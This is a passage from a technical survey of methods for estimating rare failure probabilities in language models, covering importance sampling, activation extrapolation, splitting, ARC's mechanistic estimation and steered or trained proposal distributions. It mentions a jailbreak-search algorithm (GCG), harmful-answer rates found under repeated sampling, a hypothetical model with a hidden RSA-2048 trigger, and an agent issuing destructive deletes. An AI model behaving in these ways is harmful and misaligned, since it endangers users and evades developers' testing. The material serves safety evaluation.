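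Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the input as a whole. Its proposal distribution gives each input x a probability proportional to D(x) × exp(z(x)/T), where z(x) is the target's score on x. Sampling directly from this distribution is infeasible because normalizing it would require a sum over every possible input. MHIS instead takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step, it picks a position, uses the gradient to suggest a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the long-run frequency of each input match its probability under the proposal. The suggestion step comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreak prompts. Wu and Hilton discarded the first third of the walk, which still depends on the starting point, and computed the estimate from the remaining 65,536 inputs.

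Any red-teaming method can become an importance-sampling method if someone can compute the importance weights. Nobody can compute them for a human red team, because nobody knows how likely a person was to write a given prompt.

If ITGIS or MHIS samples no failing inputs, its estimate is zero. The other two methods don't need a failing input. They fit a probability distribution to the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its output) and extrapolate that distribution to the rare event. Wu and Hilton call this *activation extrapolation*.

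Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is a simple baseline of this kind. (A *logit* is a token's score.) GLD measures how far the target's score falls short of the highest score on each of 65,536 inputs from D, treats these shortfalls as normally distributed, and calculates the probability of a shortfall of zero or less. If the average shortfall is 12 with a standard deviation of 2, zero is six standard deviations away and the probability is about 10⁻⁹. If the standard deviation were 2.2, the probability would be 25 times as large, so small errors in the assumed distribution can change the estimate greatly. In practice, Wu and Hilton used a similar formula with four constants fitted to the known probabilities.

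Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) gets more information from the same runs by recombining them. Just before these models score the tokens, they have reduced the input to a vector of 512 numbers.

1. Run the model on 65,536 inputs from D and store the vector for each.
2. Rescale the vectors so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. Find the shortest rescaled vector for which the model would output the target, and take its direction.
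4. Split every stored vector into a part along that direction and a remainder.
5. Combine every part with every remainder, which gives about 4.3 billion synthetic vectors, and report the share that would produce the target.

The last step takes little computation because, for each remainder, the parts that produce the target form a single interval. A program can sort the parts and count those in the interval without trying every pair.

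Suppose the target needs an unusual part and an unusual remainder, which are independent and each have probability 10⁻⁴. The true probability of the target is then 10⁻⁸. About 6.6 of the stored inputs have the right part and about 6.6 have the right remainder, so about 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations produce the target, which is also a share of 10⁻⁸. Naive sampling with the same number of runs would almost certainly have produced no examples of the target. Recombining would not help, however, if the target depended only on the part along the chosen direction, because no stored input would have the right part.

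QLD's weak point is that it treats the part and the remainder as independent, while the rescaling ensures only that they are uncorrelated. Uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent, for example if both tend to be extreme on the same inputs. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy improved and then levelled off, remaining lower than that of importance sampling. They blame the independence assumption, because the other sources of error should shrink with more samples.

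### Scoring the estimates

Squared error is a poor way to compare such estimates. If an event has probability 10⁻⁹, an estimate of zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸. An estimate that is 10% off for an event of probability 10⁻⁵ is far better, but its squared error is a million times larger.

Wu and Hilton used the *Itakura–Saito loss*, which depends only on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

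loss = r − ln(r) − 1.

The loss is zero when the estimate is exactly right, and it punishes underestimates more than overestimates:

| Size of the error | Loss if the estimate is too low | Loss if the estimate is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 10 times | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 times | 94 | 3.6 |

Several of the methods often return an estimate of zero, which has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore corrected each estimate x to axᶜ + b before scoring it. For each method and distribution, they chose the a, b and c that minimised the loss against the known true probabilities of all tokens except the one being scored. In place of naive sampling, they scored the best constant guess.

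Average losses over the eight distributions were as follows:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, did best, followed by QLD. GLD barely beat a constant estimate. ITGIS got worse as the models grew, and MHIS had the lowest loss on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens.

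Even the best of these scores, about 1.48, is not very good, since an estimator whose every estimate was 3.8 times too low, or 11 times too high, would have the same loss. The scores are also averages, and losses vary widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for prompts that follow a simple repeated pattern, while ITGIS had 2.30, hardly better than a constant estimate. For Spanish text, ITGIS did better, with a loss of 1.66 against 2.19 for MHIS. A tester therefore wouldn't know in advance which method to use on a new distribution.

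The study's setup also differs greatly from the failures people worry about. Real prompts don't consist of independent tokens, and a developer who feared one particular token could filter it out. Wu and Hilton acknowledge both limits. *Low probability estimation in language models*, their summary of the work, adds that more advanced sampling methods from the literature might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS. They did not try these methods because they were more interested in activation extrapolation.

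### Scoring without the answers

Wu and Hilton's correction requires the true probabilities, which a tester in practice is trying to estimate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, therefore scored the methods' raw estimates on the same benchmark. This required a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero.

Their loss integrates |t − p| / (t + s)^α over t between the true probability p and the estimate. It then multiplies the result by p^(α−2) so that an error of a given ratio gets about the same penalty for rare and very rare events. The small shift s keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. With α = 2 and no shift, this is exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. With α = 1.5 and no shift, a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate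 both give a loss of about 3.0.

The results for QLD suggest that it is risky to fit a correction on events common enough to sample and then apply it to rarer events whose true probabilities are unknown. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD's estimates are generally too high, and that the excess grows as events become rarer, so a correction that works at 10⁻⁴ would probably be too small at 10⁻⁹.

### Multilevel splitting

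Parulekar and Liu also added their own method, based on *multilevel splitting*, which writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. In the eight-digit code example, a tester starts with 1,000 random codes and keeps those that begin with a 7, about 10% of them. The tester copies the survivors until there are 1,000 again, redraws the digits after the first, and keeps the codes whose second digit is also a 7. After eight rounds, the estimate is the product of the eight survival rates, about 0.1⁸ = 10⁻⁸. This takes 8,000 codes and has a relative error of about 27%.

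Splitting requires a measure of how close an input is to causing a failure. If the model's behaviour stays the same until all eight digits match, the tester cannot rank the codes, so there are no intermediate levels to use. The secret 128-bit input described earlier could defeat the method for the same reason.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues brought splitting to neural networks in 2019, in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. As Parulekar and Liu describe it, they applied the method to image classifiers and moved the surviving pictures around by small random steps. Text doesn't allow such small steps, because one token can't change gradually into another. Parulekar and Liu therefore apply splitting to the model's activations, which are continuous:

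1. Run the model on 65,536 inputs from D, store the activations near the end of the network, and rescale them as QLD does.
2. Fit a distribution to the rescaled activations. They used a Student-t distribution, which gives extreme values more probability than a normal distribution does.
3. Take 2,000 stored activations and score each one by how far the target token is ahead of, or behind, its strongest rival.
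4. Keep the best-scoring 40%, copy them until there are 2,000 again, and move each copy by 900 random steps that follow the fitted distribution but never fall below the current level.
5. Repeat until the level reaches zero, where the target wins, and multiply the survival rates.

Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels, or roughly 40 million evaluations of the last part of the network. Parulekar and Liu report that this takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD and three to seven times as long as importance sampling.

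### The best estimator depends on the cost of error

With the new loss and no correction, the two methods that use activations beat importance sampling, which reverses Wu and Hilton's ranking. The table shows average losses over the eight distributions:

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | α = 1.5, 2 layers | α = 1.5, 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | α = 2, 2 layers | α = 2, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
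| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 84,000 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,000 | 860 |
| Splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,500 |

The enormous losses for importance sampling come largely from estimates of zero. For an event of probability 10⁻⁷, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 330 with α = 1.5 and about 300,000 with α = 2. These losses depend on the shift s, which the evaluator chooses, and Parulekar and Liu found that the losses of ITGIS and MHIS fall steeply as s grows. They also fixed a bug in the published QLD code, which improved QLD's results.

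The reversal doesn't show that Wu and Hilton were wrong, because they measured how informative each method's output is after calibration, while Parulekar and Liu measured how good the raw number is. The raw number is closer to what a safety claim would rest on. But a sensible tester would take an estimate of zero as a sign that the search had failed, not as a probability of zero.

The choice between QLD and splitting depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. When both are penalized equally, splitting has the lower loss on the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two methods nearly tie on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized more, QLD has the lower loss on all three because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that QLD may be preferable for auditing catastrophic risks, while splitting may suit a developer who has to investigate every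 alarm.

QLD's estimates are not upper bounds, though. About nine-tenths of its average loss of 2,000 on the two-layer model comes from the hexadecimal distribution, where its loss was 14,600. No overestimate of a probability in this range could produce a loss nearly that large, so QLD must have badly underestimated the probabilities of some of those events.

Neither method's raw estimates are accurate enough for a claim with a stated ε. With α = 1.5, a loss of 28 is what an estimator would get if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 250. (A few very bad estimates can dominate an average like this, so the typical error may be much smaller.)

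Splitting also depends heavily on the distribution fitted in its second step. Parulekar and Liu tested this on 12 hexadecimal targets by counting estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. They found one with their default distribution and 11 with a normal distribution, which has thinner tails. More splitting doesn't correct this error, because the procedure estimates the probability of failure under the fitted distribution, not under D. Some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any input.

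The benchmark is noisy for the rarest events. An event of probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 2³² runs, so the estimate used as its "true" probability has a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu excluded targets with few occurrences, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD at α = 1.5, so the ranking of these two methods is less certain than it appears in the table.

### Estimating without a failing input

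Importance sampling and adversarial training are both limited by the need to find inputs that cause failures. Wu and Hilton illustrate this limitation with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Finding an input that produces one particular code is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that code as zero. But someone who knows that the model computes a hash can treat its output as random and estimate the probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, without running the model.

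Xu's post for the Alignment Research Center makes the same argument with an example closer to safety. Suppose the judge flags an action as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 specific directions at once, and each extreme is caused by a different known feature inside the model. If the features are independent and each is active on one input in 100, all 20 are active together with probability (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. A few thousand runs are enough to measure each feature's frequency and so estimate this probability, even though no feasible number of runs would show all 20 active together.

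This estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the features are independent. The probability rises to 10⁻²⁰ if the features form ten independent pairs, with both features in a pair always active together, and to 1 in 100 if all 20 are always active together. An accurate estimate of this kind therefore requires knowing how the features are related.

ARC's plan is to train the model until such an estimate is acceptably small. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training on the failing inputs that the search finds. Training against an estimate that needs no failing input could reduce failures that no red team can produce. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a model that behaves catastrophically when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published number so large that no one has factored it yet. A red team cannot write that prompt without factoring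 the number, but the developer would still want to train the behaviour away.

The simplest version of the idea treats the judge as the last few layers of a larger network and works through that network layer by layer. The tester describes D by the mean of each input number and the covariance of each pair, then calculates the mean and covariance the next layer's activations would have if the inputs were normally distributed. The tester treats those activations as normally distributed too, and repeats the calculation up to the output. The final distribution gives the estimated probability of a failure.

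A normal distribution is a crude description, so the Alignment Research Center also proposes describing each layer as a sum of independent features. The method would learn these features by minimising a calculated error instead of one measured on samples, so that rare events could affect the error even if no sample contained them. But this error is still an average over D, and a feature that signals lethal actions would hardly improve the description of ordinary inputs, so the method might never learn it. According to the post, finding an error measure that gives such features enough weight is a major open question.

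### Where layer-by-layer estimates go wrong

The Alignment Research Center considers the layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed, for two reasons that its own researchers found.

One problem is that the framework loses information about how the network computed each number. Let h be a complicated function that returns 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest. The first layer of a network computes h(x) and passes on both x and the result. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results match. They always match, so the true probability of a 1 is 100%. But h is too complicated for the description of the first layer to record how h(x) depends on x, so the tester treats the stored result as a coin flip independent of x and estimates 50%.

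The error can grow quickly. If a failure required 20 such matches, each with its own function, it would occur on every input, but the estimate would be 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. To avoid this error, an estimator would have to detect that two layers perform the same calculation, which requires describing all the layers together.

Describing all the layers together leads to the other problem, consistency. A probability distribution over a network's activations may include combinations that no input could produce. Suppose a network checks its own activations for consistency and takes a harmful action only if the check fails. The check always passes on real inputs, but an estimator using such a distribution would still give it some chance of failing, and would therefore report a risk that doesn't exist.

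If the distribution includes only combinations that some input produces, the estimate is the exact failure probability for some set of real inputs, so it can be above zero only if a failing input exists. Suppose a function has a 50% chance of never failing and a 50% chance of failing on exactly one of N inputs, and nobody can efficiently tell which case holds. A reasonable estimate of its failure probability is 1/(2N), but computing this estimate with such a distribution would first require establishing that a failing input exists, which is the search the estimator was meant to avoid.

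ARC concludes that estimates should not come from a probability distribution over activations. They might instead come from summary statistics, such as means and correlations, that need not be fully consistent with each other.

The Alignment Research Center also accepts that, for the reason given earlier, no efficient method can estimate every failure probability accurately, so it pursues a weaker goal. Its example is a model that fails when the input satisfies a logical formula, which is a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₃ is false, or x₄ is true". A random input satisfies each three-part clause with probability 7/8. Multiplying these probabilities gives an estimate of (7/8)³ = 67% for a formula with three clauses. The true figure for the formula in the post is 62.5%, or 20 of the 32 possible inputs.

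For a formula picked at random, multiplying in this way gives the right answer on average, even if finding a satisfying input is infeasible. For a formula that a training process selected because it is easy to satisfy, the result could be badly wrong. ARC hopes that an estimator could use whatever information the training process used to make the selection, since the training process is itself a program with limited computing time. The post says that in experiments up to then, ARC's methods had not beaten importance sampling.

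### The programme in 2026

ARC has since set itself a more concrete target, which *Competing with sampling* calls the *matching sampling principle*. Under this principle, every network has an explanation of its structure, about as long as its list of weights, that lets an estimator predict the network's average output as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. The estimator must be *mechanistic*, meaning that it derives its answer from the network's structure rather than by generalising from sampled runs.

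An explanation could yield an accurate estimate just because the answer is written into it. To rule this out, ARC splits the input into a context and a random remainder, and requires accurate estimates for randomly chosen contexts that could not have been listed in the explanation in advance. In a more practical version, a second program builds the explanation while the network trains, using about as much compute as the training itself. The post argues that doubling the compute would be a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

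A method that was only as accurate as sampling would not be enough for rare failures. When the failure probability p is small, sampling with N runs has an expected squared error of about p/N. For p = 10⁻⁹ and N = 65,536, the square root of this is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, more than a hundred times p, so an estimate of zero would meet the standard. The programme's usefulness for safety depends on the expectation that a method which never does worse than sampling will do much better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. The post illustrates the possible gain with a judge that flags an output only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability 10⁻⁶. Measuring the conditions separately takes about 3 million samples, compared with about 10¹⁸ to observe all three at once.

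In 2025, ARC reported two methods that compete with sampling. One is for a geometric problem equivalent to finding the probability that a one-layer ReLU network with random weights outputs all zeros. The other, *cumulant propagation*, is for deeper networks with random weights. It extends the layer-by-layer calculation from means and covariances to relationships among three or more activations at once. ARC has experiments supporting this second method and is still working on a proof.

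A 2026 paper by Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, *Estimating the Expected Output of Wide Random MLPs More Efficiently than Sampling*, extends the work on networks with random weights. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain layered network.) According to Parulekar and Liu, the paper's algorithms can outperform sampling, including for low-probability events.

A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, though, and the failures that matter for safety are mostly learned. The case closest to a trained model in ARC's 2025 account is a network with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the output weights. ARC described its progress on that case as substantial but incomplete, and it expects cumulant propagation to fail there because training can make the complicated relationships that the method leaves out as important as the simple ones it tracks.

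## Estimating rare outputs for a fixed prompt

In Wu and Hilton's methods, the input is random and determines the output. When outputs are sampled, each prompt has its own elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to it fails. Estimating that probability needs different methods, because they have to find rare answers, which may be hundreds of tokens long, rather than rare prompts.

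### What a single answer hides

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five openly available chat models 313 harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. Each model answered every question once at temperature 0 and 10,000 times at temperature 1, which samples from the model's unmodified probabilities. A small language model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as a failure.

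| Model | Questions with a harmful answer at temperature 0 | Questions with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A tester who took one answer per question would have found five failures in Llama-3.1-8B and might have called it safe. The number of samples also affects which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B does better than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples per question and worse after that.

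Some of these failures may be the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions, even if the model never failed. The actual error rate is probably lower, because even if every flag on Olmo-3-7B were false, the rate would be about 1 in 50,000. With the same error rate on Llama-3.1-8B, false flags would account for at most 18 of the 74 percentage points, so most of the effect is probably real.

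This brute-force test took about 3 million answers per model. Even so, if a question produced no failures in 10,000 samples, we can conclude only that its elicitation probability is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴, by the zero-failure rule.

### Why the weights are hard to control

Importance sampling carries over from inputs to outputs: the tester draws answers from a proposal that fails often and reweights them. A language model makes this easier in one respect, because anyone who can run it can calculate the exact probability of any given answer. The weight of an answer y is a product with one factor per token,

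w(y) = ∏ p(yₜ | earlier tokens) / q(yₜ | earlier tokens),

where p is the original model and q is the proposal.

Small differences in token probabilities compound over a long answer. If the original model gives each token 1.1 times the probability that the proposal gives it, the answer's weight after 200 tokens is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁸. One such answer would outweigh all the others in its batch combined.

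The estimate's precision depends on how much the weights differ between failures, so a large factor does no harm if all failures share it. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that most ratios lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Over 200 tokens, 1,000 sampled failures are then worth about as much as 135 equally weighted ones, or less than one if the standard deviation is 0.2.

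The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective number of failures is 100 when 100 failures have equal weights, but only about 4 when one of them has 100 times the weight of each of the others. The relative error of the estimate is roughly one over the square root of this number, so it is about 10% in the first case and about 50% in the second.

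A low effective sample size reliably indicates a problem, but a high one is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate, because the formula includes only the sampled failures. Suppose 90% of a model's failures take one form and 10% take another, and the proposal produces only the less common form. The sampled weights may all be nearly equal, which makes the effective sample size high even though the estimate is ten times too low. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the true variation in weights can be arbitrarily large while the measured effective sample size stays high.

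### Steering the original model

Angell and colleagues create their proposal with *activation steering*, which shifts the model's internal activations in a fixed direction as it generates text, to make the failure more common. They can adjust the strength of the shift, mix the steered model's next-token probabilities with the original ones, and switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens.

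Handing over to the original model early greatly limits the weights, because every later factor is exactly 1. A ratio of 1.1 per token compounds to only 6.7 over 20 tokens. Mixing the two models equally at each token limits each token's ratio to 2, but the weight can still reach 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, over 200 tokens. Drawing half of the whole answers from the original model would limit the total weight to 2, as it does when the inputs are random.

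The ideal proposal would be the original model restricted to its own failures. Every weight would then equal the elicitation probability, so one sample would be enough. Nobody can sample from this proposal directly, so Angell and colleagues look for the setting closest to it. They run a pilot with randomly chosen settings, judge the answers, and pick the setting that gives the pilot's failures the highest average log-probability, counting each failure by its weight. This is the *cross-entropy method*. For the harmful questions, they ran the pilot on a tenth of the questions and used one chosen setting for all of them.

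They report estimating probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ with 500 samples per question. Their estimates matched the brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The same approach worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for made-up facts, on 20 leading questions of each kind. The advantage over brute-force sampling was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behavior.

The check against brute force is weakest for the rarest failures, where the method would be most useful. A reference value of 10⁻⁴ means one failure in 10,000 samples, for which the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison also leaves out questions with no failure in the reference run. A question with a true failure probability of 10⁻⁵ is therefore included only if at least one of its 10,000 samples failed. Its reference value is then at least 10⁻⁴, so a correct estimate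 would appear to be at least ten times too low.

Some of the published estimates are far too small to check with 10,000 ordinary samples. For one question, the estimated probability on Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹². That might be right, but importance sampling also produces very small numbers when the proposal misses the main way in which a model fails.

### Training a proposal

Yang and colleagues use a copy of the model with slightly altered weights as the proposal. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains the copy to make a chosen event more frequent and penalises it for departing from the original model's next-token probabilities. During training, the penalty gets stronger when the effective sample size falls below a target and weaker when it is above the target.

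A yes/no failure predicate gives such training little guidance, because every sample gets a "no" until the failure first occurs. The method therefore needs a separate signal that varies smoothly. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that obtains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. The probability of the command alone could serve as the signal, since the failure can't happen without it. Some samples are wasted if the signal also favours harmless outputs, but if it leaves out some of the ways the failure can happen, the estimate will probably be too low, and the penalty can't correct that.

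They tested the method on 319 harmless events, most of them of the form "this token appears somewhere in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens". The tester can check the probabilities of these events independently, even at 10⁻⁹. To do so, the tester runs the original model normally and adds up the probability of the target token at every position up to and including its first appearance, or at all positions if it never appears. The expected value of this sum is exactly the probability of the event, so the tester averages it over many runs. For example, if the token has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at each of 50 positions, a run in which it never appears still gives 10⁻⁹. The reference values for the rarest events had standard errors of around 1%, which makes them a much better reference than one failure in 10,000.

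For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, the method took on average over 800 times less computation than naive sampling, including the computation used to train the proposal. With 50-token outputs, about 1,100 samples were enough to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, while naive sampling needed 92 million. With only 128 samples, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 15. On Gemma-2, which has 2.6 billion parameters, the method needed about four times as many samples as on GPT-2 Small for 10-token outputs, but still far fewer than naive sampling.

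Training a proposal for a single-token event uses 38,400 sampled outputs, so the method is wasteful for common events. For one with a probability of 2.6 × 10⁻³ (three common words appearing in a given order), it cost about 60 times as much as naive sampling. The gains were also smaller for compound events:

| Event on GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | Probability | Fewer samples by a factor of | Less computation by a factor of |
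|---|---|---|---|
| "the", then "was", then "connect" | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,090 | 35 |
| The same words in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 196 | 11 |

The event in the second row is only about three times as likely as the event in the first, but the proposal has to cover six possible word orders. Harmful answers can differ in many more than six ways.

These results are strong evidence that a trained proposal can estimate probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, but weaker evidence that it can do so for the failures people worry about. In the single-token tests, the training signal was the log-probability of the target token, which is close to the best signal possible. The method is also unnecessary for those events, because the reference calculation is simpler and more accurate. Yang and colleagues chose them because realistic failures this rare have no known probabilities to check estimates against.

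### Extrapolating from a less safe version

A developer who has trained a model to fail less often usually still has the earlier version. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, by Pernice and Aranguri, uses that version to avoid reweighting. Their method, logit-path extrapolation, interpolates between the two models' token scores and measures the failure rate at several points where failures are common. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate and extends the line to the model of interest. On the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen 3 4B, they report needing 30 times fewer runs than naive sampling.

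If the measured failure rates at three evenly spaced points are 10%, 3% and 0.9%, each step divides the rate by about 3.3. Five more steps at the same ratio would give a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The weakness of this extrapolation is its assumption that the ratio stays constant. The ratio has to change at the upper end, because no failure rate exceeds 100%, and no theorem guarantees that it is constant at lower rates.

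Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, get the line from a single point. In their introductory example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret tokens safely. The model fails if it writes a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. A test of 2,000 runs typically produces no failures either before or after the fine-tuning, so it can't show whether the fine-tuning helped. Finding out by counting failures directly took a few hundred thousand runs.

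Let α be the position on a scale that runs from the fine-tuned model, at −1, through the earlier model, at 0, and on to models that fail often. Let P(α) be the failure rate there. P(α) is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so the slope of its logarithm is

d log P(α) / dα = the average of d log p_α(y) / dα over failing answers y,

where the failing answers come from the model at α. A program can calculate the quantity on the right for each sampled failure from token probabilities that it already has. One batch of answers therefore gives both a failure rate and a slope.

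In the example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at α = 4.5, a rate of 12%. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units away, so a slope of 1.5 per unit would give an estimated failure rate of 0.12 × e^(−8.25), or about 3 × 10⁻⁵. An error of 0.1 in the slope would change this estimate by a factor of 1.7.

The batch needs to be taken far enough from the models of interest to contain a useful number of failures, but close enough that the failure curve is still roughly straight. ALE finds a suitable point without judging any answers, though the scan requires additional samples. At each α, it measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the earlier model's, and it uses these measurements to make a rough estimate of the failure curve's shape.

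Reichherzer and colleagues then compared ALE with direct counts for 41 targets, which had rates down to about 10⁻⁵ and at least five observed failures each. With 1,024 judged answers per measurement point, 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the count. The direct counts are rough for the rarest targets, because with five failures the 95% interval runs from about a third of the count to 2.3 times the count. All the targets were short pieces of code from one 8-billion-parameter model, and programs judged the answers, which avoids the uncertainty of a language-model judge.

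### Leaving the original model alone

Two further methods generate text with the original model only. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, change how many times the model continues each partial answer:

1. Start N answers, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the original model extend each one by a set number of tokens.
3. Sort the partial answers into groups by how likely they seem to end in failure. The sign can be a score for the text so far or the model's internal activations.
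4. Give every group about the same number of places. Copy partial answers in small groups and drop some from large ones, and divide each group's total weight equally among its new members.
5. Repeat until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of those that fail.

Suppose 2 of 100 partial answers look worrying after 20 tokens. Each group gets 50 places, so each worrying answer has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004 and each ordinary one has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196. If five of the worrying answers end in failure and none of the ordinary ones do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. At that rate, 100 samples drawn the usual way would contain 0.2 failures on average.

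Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average whatever rule the tester uses to form the groups. The weights always add up to 1, so the estimate can't exceed 1, whereas an importance-sampling estimate can. But a bad rule makes the estimate noisy. In the example, one failure among the 50 ordinary-looking answers would add 0.0196, ten times the rest of the estimate. The method therefore helps little if failures come late in the answer and without warning.

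Because the samples represent the original model rather than one particular failure, a tester can also apply a different failure predicate to them later. Samples from a proposal trained for the old predicate may contain hardly any examples of the new failure. Liu and colleagues report better efficiency and reliability than naive sampling on several safety tasks, with both small and large models.

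*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that physicists use to study rare changes in molecules. The method takes a random walk through complete answers. At each step, a program cuts the current answer at some point and has a model write a new ending. Roughly, the program keeps the new version if its score is more extreme, and otherwise keeps it only some of the time. Several walks, each weighted towards extreme scores to a different degree, cover the range from ordinary to very rare answers, and a statistical method called MBAR combines their results to estimate probabilities.

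The original model's probability cancels from the numerator and denominator of the weights here, so they depend only on an answer's score and not on a product over hundreds of tokens. However, successive answers are similar, and a walk can stay near one kind of extreme answer without reaching another.

Dorman and colleagues demonstrated this method on an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, using it to estimate how often the model writes text that is very hard to read. They could check the results by direct sampling only for the more common readability scores. Yang and colleagues later tested the method on their own single-token events, giving it 1.38 times the computation their own method used. It did well on moderately frequent events but recorded no hits for events rarer than about 10⁻⁵. This test was run by a rival team on events quite unlike a readability score, so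 it doesn't show that the method fails for its intended purpose.

### The methods side by side

| Method | What makes failures common | How the tester chooses where to measure | How the result returns to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered proposals (Angell and colleagues) | Shifted activations | Judged pilot run | Importance weights |
| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Altered copy of the model | Training, adjusted by effective sample size | Importance weights |
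| Logit-path extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | Path towards a less safe version | Judged runs at several points | Straight line through log failure rates |
| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Path through two versions and beyond | Scan without judging | Slope from one batch, with importance weights as a check |
| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | More continuations of worrying partial answers | Groups at fixed checkpoints | Weights carried along with each partial answer |
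| Markov-chain sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | Random walk that favours extreme scores | Several strengths of preference | Weights based on the score |

The evidence for them is hard to compare, because each team used its own failures and its own measure of success:

| Method | Parameters | Check on the estimates | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered proposals | 1–14 billion | 10,000 direct samples per question | 10–20 times fewer samples near 10⁻⁴ |
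| Iterative Unalignment | 0.12 and 2.6 billion | Independent calculation from token probabilities, for most events | Over 800 times less computation below 10⁻⁷ on the smaller model |
| Logit-path extrapolation | 4 billion | Comparison with naive sampling | 30 times fewer runs |
| ALE | 8 billion | Direct counts of at least five failures | 37 of 41 within a factor of three, down to about 10⁻⁵ |
| Weighted Ensemble | Small and large models | Proof that the estimate is right on average | More efficient than naive sampling on several safety tasks |
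| Markov-chain sampling | 8 million | Direct samples of the more common scores | Full range of probabilities for readability and for the likelihood of the text |

Naive sampling needs more samples in proportion to how rare the output is, so any method that works at 10⁻⁸ will show a larger gain over it than one tested at 10⁻⁴. The factor of 800 therefore doesn't mean that Iterative Unalignment is 40 times better than steering.

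### Failures that take several forms

The harder half of Reichherzer and colleagues' tests gives the most useful comparison between reweighting and extrapolation. In these tests, the model writes whole functions and can introduce a security flaw in more than one way. For each target they calculated *coverage*, the share of the directly observed failures whose program also appeared among the failures in ALE's batch. The other numbers are the estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 means the two are equal. The estimates in the last column use a measurement point chosen with a judged pilot, following Angell and colleagues' criterion, but on ALE's path between model versions and without steering.

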